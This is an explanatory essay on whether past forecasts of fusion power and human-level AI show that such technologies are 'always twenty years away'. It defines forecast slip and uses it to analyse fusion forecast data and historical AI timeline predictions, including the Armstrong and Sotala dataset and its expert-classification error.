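# "Always Twenty Years Away": Past Technology Forecasts and AI Timelines

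## What "always twenty years away" claims

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually human level. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the dates they named have passed without the machine they described. People who doubt today's timelines often point to that record, and often adapt a joke about fusion power, the generation of electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. The original joke is that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The AI version is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The joke can mean several things, and which one the speaker means determines whether it is accurate and whether it gives a reason to discount a current forecast.

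### From fusion to AI

The fusion joke is evidently older than its first traceable appearance in print. The earliest example in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, an entry in a collection of sayings and their sources, comes from a 1990 issue of *BusinessWeek*. The physicist Robert L. Park of the University of Maryland remarked there that people had been saying "Fusion is 30 years away—and always will be", and added that it now seemed to be sixty. The joke's form comes from an even older quip about Brazil as the country of the future. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* reports an unsuccessful search for the joke's source, which turned up one researcher's testimony from the 1960s that put fusion fifty years off and a 1986 conference panel that put it at 25 to 30.

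AI had its own version of the saying by 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but acknowledged Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty. Others later called this observation "Platt's law". In February 2010, a commenter on Slashdot's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* joked that humanity would be in trouble if real AI, fusion and holographic storage all came at once, "since everything is 20 years away". A November 2014 blog post by SelfAwarePatterns is titled *Human level AI is always 20 years in the future*. More recently, World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) applies the twenty-year fusion joke to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI), while Chambers (2026) uses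 a shorter interval in the title *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*.

### Dates, distances and slip

People who joke that a technology is "always twenty years away" may mean that forecasters tend to answer "twenty years", that the technology is still just as far off ten years later, or that it never arrives. Most probably mean all three, but each claim can be true while the others are false.

The *forecast date* is the year in which a forecaster expects the technology to arrive. The *forecast distance* is the number of years between the making of the forecast and that date. *Slip* is the number of years by which the forecast date moves later for each calendar year that passes:

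slip = (later forecast date − earlier forecast date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

In an invented example, two groups each have three forecasters, who speak in 2000, 2010 and 2020 respectively. Everyone in group A says "in twenty years", while everyone in group B says "2040".

| Year of forecast | Group A: date (distance) | Group B: date (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2020 (20 years) | 2040 (40 years) |
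| 2010 | 2030 (20 years) | 2040 (30 years) |
| 2020 | 2040 (20 years) | 2040 (20 years) |

Over twenty years, Group A's forecast date moves twenty years later, a slip of 1, so the technology stays equally far away. Group B's date does not move, a slip of 0, so the technology gets a year closer every year. Both groups give the same answer in 2020, so that year's forecasts alone cannot show which group's date has slipped. A forecast of "twenty years" is not evidence of slip unless it is compared with earlier forecasts.

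Slip can take values other than 0 and 1. A Usenet poster quoted by Barry Popik objected in 2006 that fusion had been forty years away thirty years earlier and was now only twenty-five years away. On those figures, the forecast date had moved from 2016 to 2031, fifteen years in thirty, which is a slip of one half. If that rate held, fusion would arrive in 2056. In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Turchi (2022) recalls that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty years old, and so on. The distance grew by a year each year, so the slip was 2. Slip can also be negative, when forecasters bring their date forward.

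Bostrom (2014) described a slip of 1 for AI in *Superintelligence*, writing that the expected arrival of machines with human-level general intelligence had been "receding at a rate of one year per year" since the 1940s. That description fits the newest form of the joke badly. Chambers quotes a passage in which "timelines have compressed" and the heads of the major AI laboratories expect AGI within a few years. If the usual answer has gone from twenty years to five or ten, AGI is no longer "perpetually" the same distance away.

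A forecaster with a slip of 0 is consistent but can still be wrong. Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in 1955. He predicted there that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control "within the next two decades", as quoted in an International Atomic Energy Agency (2008) booklet on the history of fusion research. When reporters at the next conference asked how much longer it would take, he replied "Twenty minus two", according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. He had kept almost the same date, and it was wrong. Vinge also gave fixed dates in 1993. To avoid "relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

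### Each claim without the others

Forecasts can cluster at twenty years even if the predicted wait later shrinks. For example, all hundred members of a group might say twenty years in 2020 and ten years in 2030. The median wait can also stay the same without any clustering. Forecasts might range from five years to a century in every decade while the median stays at forty years.

In practice the two are harder to separate, because the usual evidence pools forecasts from many decades. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested what they call the folk theorem that AI is always 15 to 25 years in the future, and found that this was the most common range in a collection of forecasts going back to the 1950s. If forecasters in each of those decades favoured the same distance, the group slipped by about a year per year, but individual forecasters may not have.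 Suppose one person says 2020 in the year 2000, another says 2030 in 2010, and a third says 2040 in 2020, and none of them ever changes their mind. The collection then has a slip of 1, even though each forecaster has a slip of 0. This could easily happen if the people who publish a date are mostly those who think the technology is about twenty years off.

Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for forecasters because it is near enough to command attention, far enough to leave room for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe, and perhaps about as long as the rest of the forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) lists 81 predictions of innovations "five to 10 years" away and explains the appeal of that phrase in much the same way. Since the magazine searched for the phrase, its list cannot show that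 five to ten years is more popular than any other distance. It does show that a forecast with a stock number can turn out right. In 1997 *Wired* reported a forecast that film fans would be downloading movies within five to ten years. They did come to download them, though Reel.com didn't lead the way as expected.

A technology can also arrive after decades in which the predicted wait never got shorter. Turchi recalls that people used to tell the thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. A constant prediction need not even be a mistake. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, the expected number of rolls remaining is twenty, and that estimate is correct each time.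 Similarly, a technology that had a one-in-twenty chance of arriving each year, regardless of what had happened before, would be "always twenty years away" until the year it arrived. The example assumes that the number of sides is known. Sixty rolls without a 1 would happen only about one time in twenty with such a die, so a sensible player would begin to suspect that it had more sides.

A technology may also never arrive even if forecasts of it neither cluster nor slip. Forecasters might name dates scattered over a century, stick to them, and all be wrong because the technology is impossible or nobody will pay for it. The claim that AI will never arrive therefore needs a separate argument. Bostrom grants that early forecasters were too optimistic because the difficulties proved greater than they foresaw, but this leaves open how great the difficulties are and how many remain.

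### What a forecast is about, and what to compare it with

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, but forecasters draw the line in different places. Armstrong and Sotala look for a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance"; Bostrom requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains; Vinge forecast something above human level. These differences matter for measuring slip. If a forecaster says 2030 for a machine that passes as human in conversation, and ten years later says 2045 for a machine that can do any job, the forecast may not have slipped at all, because the two dates are for different machines.

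Most careful forecasters also have a range of dates in mind. A forecaster's *median forecast* is the date by which they think the technology has an even chance of arriving. For a group, it is the middle date when the members' forecasts are put in order. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050 has a median of 2050. An arrival in 2029 would surprise them but wouldn't prove their forecast wrong.

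The remaining terms come from the psychology of prediction. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguish what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first includes the plot and the author's style, and the second includes the sales of other novels. The similar cases are the *reference class*, and how often an outcome occurred among them is its *base rate*. Forecasting from the reference class instead of from the details of the case is the *outside view*, which Kahneman and Tversky called the "external approach". They recommend it because plans fail in more ways than planners imagine. A building opens on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. With ten such hazards, each independent and each with a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least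 one occurs is about 65 percent.

The outside view may not settle the matter for AI, because Kahneman and Tversky themselves warn that some questions have little or no usable reference class. One of their examples is the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia, which is similar in kind to the date of human-level AI. They suggest a partial solution, which is to change the unit of comparison. Development projects in different industries may have incomparable costs but comparable cost overruns, as percentages of the budget. Similarly, fusion reactors and thinking machines have little in common as engineering, but we can compare their slip, or how fast their forecast dates moved.

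The forecaster still has to choose a reference class, and that choice can decide the answer. Someone who groups AI with fusion will expect delay. But Armstrong and Sotala illustrate the outside view with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who grouped AI with transistors, hard drives and network capacity, all of which had improved exponentially, and concluded that AI would do the same.

### Two opposite lessons

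People who agree that experts have forecast technology badly still draw opposing conclusions about AI. One conclusion is that today's forecasts of human-level AI deserve less confidence because past ones failed. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, an analysis by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, finds that some of the earliest published predictions support the impression of widespread over-optimism in the field's first years. Its examples include a 1957 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to handle the full range of problems the human mind can "in a visible future". As the analysis notes, Simon gave no date, so the remark is good evidence of optimism at the time but doesn't do much to show that his forecast was wrong.

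The contrary conclusion is that AI's apparent distance is no reason to relax, because experts have also failed to foresee inventions that were close. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that important inventions have very often seemed decades away, even to leading scientists, five years before they appeared. He uses this to argue against waiting for a clear sign before starting work on safety. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of his essay, a reader replied that AI had had "the exact opposite problem", because it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

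Both can be right about the past, but they disagree about which errors today's forecasts resemble. The word "discount" is also ambiguous. If earlier technologies arrived later than forecast by a regular amount, the correction is to add that amount to the new date. If the earlier forecasts were merely uninformative, the correction is to ignore the new date and rely on whatever else is known, which may leave a fair chance of early arrival. Neither correction supports the conclusion that the technology will never arrive.

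The case for adding years to a forecast would be stronger if repeated surveys using the same question showed the median predicted date moving a year later each year. It would also be stronger if scored forecasts showed events arriving later than predicted much more often than earlier, or if today's forecasters used the same methods as those who failed. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that they could not tell expert predictions from non-expert ones or from past failures. This supports discounting the forecasts of that time, but it is weaker evidence against a later forecast based on a new measurement.

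A list of surprises is not enough to make the case against relaxing. If experts place 200 technologies decades away and ten arrive within five years, all ten anecdotes about technologies that looked distant shortly before they came are true, but the experts were still right about the other 190. A collection of famous misses doesn't show what share of distant-looking technologies arrive soon, which is the useful figure. Even a 5 percent chance may be worth preparing for if the stakes are high enough. AI milestones for which people wrote down dates in advance would be better evidence. Even the game of Go, a favourite example, is weaker evidence than it looks. The researcher Dave Churchill was guessing at experts' answers when he told *MIT Technology Review*, in a remark that Slate reprints, that most would have said "five to ten years" a month before the program AlphaGo appeared.

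Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of recorded forecasts of this kind and found that superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), AI researchers and the general public had all expected too little progress. This is direct evidence against a blanket rule that AI progress comes later than forecast. But it mostly concerns test scores and revenue over a short period, and Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no big effect on economic output or employment so soon.

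## Dated predictions of fusion power

Fusion is an obvious test of the joke because researchers have spent decades publishing estimates of when it will be ready. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that contain such a remark and concluded that "always 30 years away" is wrong. The estimated time remaining has changed, but much of the apparent trend depends on a handful of remarks, some of which are not forecasts.

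### Forty-five publications

Takeda and colleagues searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for terms for fusion power combined with phrases such as "years away", and followed up references in the articles they found. They converted each prediction into a number of years, using the midpoint of any range. They separated predictions for the first plant to send fusion power to the grid (a demonstration plant) from those for the first commercial plant. If an author did not specify the kind of plant, the researchers inferred it from context.

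They then fitted a straight line and a curve to each series. Their best-known figures come from the curve for the first plant, which puts fusion 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. Adding each figure to its year gives a forecast date.

| Year | Distance to first plant | Forecast date | Slip over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | – |
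| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

In these figures, the joke fits only the decade from 2002 to 2012. Before 2002, the predicted date slipped by almost two years per year, faster than the joke implies. After 2012, it stayed at about 2040.

But the 1992 figure deserves little weight, because only one of the collected remarks about a first plant dates from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 report by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, and its wording, "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", sounds more like a recollection than a forecast. The slip of 1.9 is therefore based largely on a single sentence, while the later figures are based on 22 remarks.

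The curve also gives no evidence about when fusion power will arrive. It is a parabola, so it must rise to one peak and fall symmetrically. It reaches a distance of zero in 1981 if extended backward and in 2031 if extended forward, which is nine years before the arrival date it gives for predictions made in 2022.

### Does the distance shrink?

The straight lines show only whether the distance shrank on average over the whole period. Slip equals 1 plus the slope of the line, so a constant distance has a slope of 0 and a slip of 1. The slope for the first plant is −0.25, a slip of 0.75, and the slope for the commercial plant is −0.43, a slip of 0.57. One sentence of the paper swaps these two slopes, but the next sentence and the table of results give them correctly. Refitting the line to the quotations that Takeda and colleagues list also gives −0.25 for the first plant.

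Both slopes differ from the zero slope that a constant distance would give, but the remarks are too scattered for either difference to be statistically significant. If the true distance had never changed, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about one time in five for the first plant and one time in six for the commercial plant. For the first plant, a 95 percent confidence interval for the slip runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.15, which includes the value of 1 that the joke implies. The straight lines therefore don't support the claim that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking."

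It does get some from the curves, which fit significantly better than a constant would. They peak at 29.2 years in 2006 for the first plant and at 53.0 years in 2001 for the commercial one. So the distance probably did vary, but it grew before it shrank. (As with the twenty-sided die, even a constant distance would not have proved the forecasters foolish.)

The predicted wait for fusion power is shrinking, but slowly. If the wait for the first plant falls by only a quarter of a year each year, the straight line reaches zero in about 2105. The line for the commercial plant reaches zero in about 2100, before the first plant would be built, which is a good reason not to take either line literally.

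### Jokes counted as forecasts

The list of quotations has 46 entries because one publication appears twice. On a generous reading, 13 of the entries are versions of the joke. "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", from a 2003 magazine article, counts as a forecast of fifty years. So does a 2011 book whose author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. Takeda and colleagues defend this by arguing that writers can choose which version of the saying to repeat, so the number reflects their own expectations.

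In the collected quotations, the number in the joke that fusion is always some number of years away is fifty from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and mostly thirty from 2018 on. This twenty-year drop may reflect a real change in expectations. But people who repeat the saying to mock it are not making forecasts, and a search for phrases like "always years" was bound to find many of them.

Eleven of the 13 quips are among the 26 entries for a commercial plant. Excluding them makes the slope steeper, about −0.6 instead of −0.43, so the quips did not create the downward trend. But the remaining 15 entries are too few to rule out a constant distance. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic and may have missed relevant publications. Some of their coding is also debatable. For example, one entry for a first power plant is the date at which an experimental reactor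 was to achieve a burning plasma, and that reactor will not generate electricity.

Takeda's later comments show how a predicted date can slip by accident when someone repeats a forecast as a number of years away. In May 2026 he told Gizmodo that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away. That means 2040 if counted from 2022, but 2044 if counted from the day he said it, although nobody had made a new forecast. He also described a recent poll that asked 4,000 people in Japan when fusion would first generate electricity. The most common answer, chosen by about 27 percent, was "within 10 years".

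### The same data, read the other way

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plotted forecasts made between 1986 and 2025 and drew a much gloomier conclusion. If we trust "the collective wisdom" of these forecasters, they write, a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not become available in the foreseeable future. Their graph shows the forecast date against the year of the prediction, so the slope of a fitted line is the number of years the forecast date slips per calendar year. The projected arrival of fusion is where that line meets the diagonal on which the two years are equal.

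This evidence is not independent, because Rafelski and Steinmetz took their data points from compilations by others, and Takeda and colleagues' review is one of the three sources they cite. The two papers can disagree about a slip between 0 and 1 because an optimist can stress that the predicted wait for fusion is shrinking, while a pessimist can stress how slowly it is shrinking.

Both sides have a stake in the question. Takeda co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, a company that supplies fusion technology. Rafelski is a co-inventor on patents for fusion concepts, and he and Steinmetz argue for small laser-driven and other unconventional methods over the large magnetic machines that have received most of the money. They would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to the largest magnetic project were working before 2039. So they are pessimistic about a rival approach rather than about fusion as a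 whole. The graph cannot support that distinction because, as they describe it, its forecasts cover all fusion projects.

### What experiments have measured

Unlike most subjects of long-range forecasts, fusion has objective physical measures of progress. To fuse, two nuclei must collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, so the fuel must be very hot. At these temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. It must also be dense enough for frequent collisions and hold its heat long enough for the reactions to replace what leaks away. The *Lawson criterion* states the combination of density, temperature and heat-confinement time a reactor needs. Physicists usually multiply these into one number, the triple product. A machine can make up for a low density with a long confinement time, or the reverse.

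A related measure is *gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in to heat the fuel. A gain above 1 means the reaction releases more energy than went into the plasma. In 1997, JET (the Joint European Torus), a magnetic machine in Britain, produced a peak of 16 megawatts of fusion power at a gain of 0.63. Rafelski and Steinmetz point out that no magnetic machine has beaten that gain in nearly three decades.

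The first gain above 1 came from a different method, in which lasers compress a small capsule of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore passed the threshold this way in December 2022, and Tammy Ma of the laboratory told Gizmodo that it had since brought its total to ten ignitions. Fusion researchers had pursued this goal for decades, so reaching it counts against reading the joke to mean that fusion never makes progress.

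A power plant needs much more than this. The usual gain figure leaves out the energy lost in running the lasers or magnets, but a plant has to produce more energy than it uses in total. The Livermore lasers fire one to three times a day, while Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory says a plant would need about ten shots per second, roughly 300,000 times as often.

The easiest fusion reaction uses two heavy forms of hydrogen as fuel, deuterium and tritium. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that seawater contains enough deuterium to power the world for 26 billion years at current rates of consumption. But tritium, the heavier of the two, is radioactive and hardly exists in nature. By Rafelski and Steinmetz's figures, a large plant would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, so the 90 grams they list for JET would last such a plant about five hours.

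The plant would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which neutrons from the reaction turn into tritium. Each neutron must yield slightly more than one tritium nucleus to cover decay and losses. The neutrons also carry about 80 percent of the energy, so the lithium structure must capture their heat. They damage whatever they hit. Rafelski and Steinmetz think this is arguably a harder problem than scaling up the existing machines. They have a stake in saying so, but Gleason also names materials as the biggest obstacle and adds that nobody has demonstrated the tritium cycle at the rates a plant requires.

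### The reply about money

Fusion researchers usually defend the early dates by saying they depended on funding that never came. Their main evidence is a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, which set out several budget paths for magnetic fusion. The most generous path led to a demonstration reactor around 1990, and slower ones led to dates as late as 2005. On the lowest path, a practical reactor might never be built. US spending later fell below even that path.

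Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, made the same argument to Gizmodo. He said that people who described fusion as a few years away were assuming adequate and steady funding, but that budgets changed with politics, and many researchers who left when funding was short never returned.

The reply is logically sound. A prediction that a programme would produce a reactor by 1990 if it were funded is not refuted when the funding never comes, but it isn't confirmed either. The fusion planners may have been right about what the money would buy, or they may have been as optimistic about engineering as the planners Kahneman and Tversky described. We cannot tell which, because the programme was not funded. An analysis from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, emphasises physics instead: even the easiest fusion reaction is so difficult that nearly seventy years of costly research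 worldwide had yielded only inadequate performance.

The defence is also less useful to a reader who only wants a date. An unconditional forecast that fusion will arrive in 1990 is a forecast about funding as well as physics. If it misjudges how much Congress will spend, the date is as wrong as if it had misjudged the plasma physics.

The best test is ITER, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor in southern France, because it did get its money. Thirty-five nations back it, and Rafelski and Steinmetz put its cost at arguably a few times that of all other fusion work ever done. Construction began in 2010, with an original target of 2018 for first plasma, the first brief operation of the machine. In 2016 ITER's council moved the target to 2025. The target had therefore moved back seven years in the six years since construction began, a slip of slightly more than one year per year.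 World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the current plan is for fusion with deuterium in 2035. This is a more demanding goal than first plasma, so the extra ten years are not all slip.

Money was therefore not the only cause of delay. But ITER's dates slipped before it had produced any plasma, so its record doesn't show that the physics was to blame. Europe's share of the steel vessel that will hold the plasma took 16 years to manufacture, and in 2016 the partners moved two of the vessel's nine sectors from European to South Korean factories. Problems with manufacturing and joint decision-making can make a plan fail even when its budget is intact and its physics is sound, and the 1976 plan might have failed for the same reasons.

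Private investment is now providing a fairer test of the argument that fusion was delayed by a lack of money. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company has raised $4 billion in total, which the company says is about 30 percent of all the capital raised by the fusion industry. If a shortage of money was the main obstacle, well-funded companies should miss their predicted dates by much less than their predecessors did.

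### Where the dates stand in late 2026

| Project | Earlier target | Target in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ITER | First plasma in 2018, then in 2025 | Deuterium fusion in 2035; no electricity |
| SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | – | Start of operation within months |
| ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | – | Power to the grid in the early 2030s |
| Polaris (Helion) | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Some electricity from fusion |
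| Orion (Helion) | Electricity by 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028; full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

ITER is currently ahead of its schedule. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the machine's core almost six months early. The last large component reached the site by October. ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, for at least 400 seconds.

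SPARC, in Massachusetts, aims at a similar gain in a much smaller machine, with stronger magnets made from newer superconductors. In August, Shankland wrote on the company's blog (*Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026) that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", first at low power and then in steps toward a gain above 1. He gave no date for passing 1. The company has tested 13 of the machine's main magnets, which outside physicists had considered the greatest risk, and its case that SPARC will pass a gain of 1 is fairly strong, since the design aims for more than 10. The case for running ARC, its first power plant, by the early 2030s is weaker. The company would have at most seven or eight years to solve the problems of fuel, materials and maintenance that it can largely leave aside for SPARC.

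Helion, based in Washington state, has set the most aggressive dates. Most other developers aim for the 2030s at the earliest, but Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft from a plant called Orion in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that in 2026 the company removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining the term. It had also said that an earlier prototype, Polaris, would show net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Its goal for Polaris is now only to show that some electricity came from fusion. The company explained that "net electricity" was poorly defined and confusing, though Neuhauser notes that the industry commonly uses the term.

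Two physicists have raised a more basic doubt in papers this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's design also assumes that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons, and Karl Lackner calculated that they probably could not. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool.

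Orion's target year is still 2028, but the target has changed from supplying electricity to a customer to something undefined. A count that recorded only the years would give Orion a slip of 0 and miss the delay. Any attempt to apply fusion's slip to AI would face the same difficulty, whether or not the two belong in one reference class.

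## Dated predictions of human-level AI

The best-known failed forecasts of human-level AI come from two of the field's founders. Simon (1965) wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Minsky (1967) predicted in *Computation* that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Later writers collected and counted dated predictions to learn what AI researchers in general expected, which two quotations cannot show. The most influential count found a cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead, but it contained a serious error.

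### Simon and Minsky in context

In Coefficient Giving's analysis of past forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) uses the original sources to date Simon's sentence to 1960. The 1965 book apparently reissued older work. The date matters in a count because "within twenty years" means by 1980 if Simon wrote it in 1960 and by 1985 if he wrote it in 1965.

In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. This is probably too generous, because comparative advantage concerns what each worker does *relatively* best. A manager who is the fastest typist in the office may still do better to leave the typing to a secretary, who has a comparative advantage in typing despite being slower. Simon could likewise expect machines to be capable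 of every job and people to keep many of those jobs. He distinguished what would be possible "technologically" from what would happen "economically".

Simon's technological forecast failed, but he did much better on the economics. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reread Simon's 1960 essay imagining the corporation of 1985 and found that its predictions about how people and machines would divide the work had held up remarkably well.

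Minsky expected the problem of AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation, which would mean between 1992 and 1997 if a generation is 25 to 30 years. In 1961 he had been more cautious, writing that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and lived until 2016.

A third famous forecast is much less reliably sourced. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that Darrach described demonstrations of the robot Shakey that never took place. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system was anywhere from four to four hundred years away, but the earliest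 record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Nobody can be sure what Minsky expected in 1970, so anyone counting past forecasts carefully would leave the quotation out.

### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser concludes that some but not all of the first AI researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He places the peak of this optimism between 1956 and 1973. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

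The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts are especially useful because he published several dates, so readers can measure how far one person's predictions slipped.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Forecast date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 years |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 16 years |
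| 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 years |

Good's predicted date hardly changed between 1959 and 1962, but between 1962 and 1970 it moved sixteen years later, a slip of 2 years per year. Some of that may reflect a more demanding definition, but the machine Good described in 1962 was already supposed to outdo Newton. This is therefore a real case of one forecaster's date receding, rather than of a new forecaster replacing an old one.

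Other prominent scientists were unconvinced. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic about computers. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Most early publications on AI did not indicate how fast their authors expected progress to be. Muehlhauser suggests that the sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject.

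Muehlhauser also thinks he might have believed the optimists at the time if he had studied the question for less than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. He admits that he cannot read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next. But if he is right, a careful outsider could have found the reasons the early forecasts failed, and a critic of today's forecasts should be able to point to similar flaws.

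After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Muehlhauser thinks a more thorough search would find others, but this is a large gap in a record that is supposed to show people "always" promising AI in twenty years.

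### Ninety-five predictions

That collection began as the database behind Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. He used the 50 percent year if the forecaster gave one, and the median answer for a group of experts. If someone dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he left the date as it was, because there were few of these, split about evenly between the two kinds. He had to use his own judgement on some phrases. "Within thirty years" could be a range, which puts AI about fifteen years away, or an end date, which puts it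 thirty years away. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong invited readers to make their own estimates and mentioned that the list included his own 2007 guess of 2207, which he no longer stood by.

The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this, because psychologists find that experts judge best when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any. They took the spread as strong evidence that experts were not forecasting well. The spread proves that many of the individual forecasts were wrong, but it is weaker evidence against the middle of the group, which can be informative even when the forecasts are far apart.

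Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s, and their time frames looked similar to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

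### The column that did not record experts

The comparison with non-experts probably rested on a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a correction for the forecasting research project AI Impacts, Grace (2016) noted that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Another column recorded how each prediction was reached, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" was on 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts, and the other 33 did not have it. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably mistaken this label for a record of which forecasters were experts.

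"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction rested on the unexplained judgement of an expert, either the forecaster or someone the forecaster relied on. A journalist who quoted researchers therefore counted as an expert, while an AI researcher who gave an argument did not. AI Impacts points out that Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was in the expert group and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were not. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups, but such repeated names made up only a little over a tenth of the data, so they were not the main reason the two groups looked alike. The larger problem was that the column divided people by whether they gave reasons on a particular occasion, which had little to do with what they knew.

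Armstrong then used an edited version of the data to regroup the forecasts by the forecasters' occupations, separating researchers working specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong found that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years, so the clustering remains after the correction. But the claim that experts forecast like laypeople no longer holds, because people with no connection to the field look much more pessimistic than everyone else.

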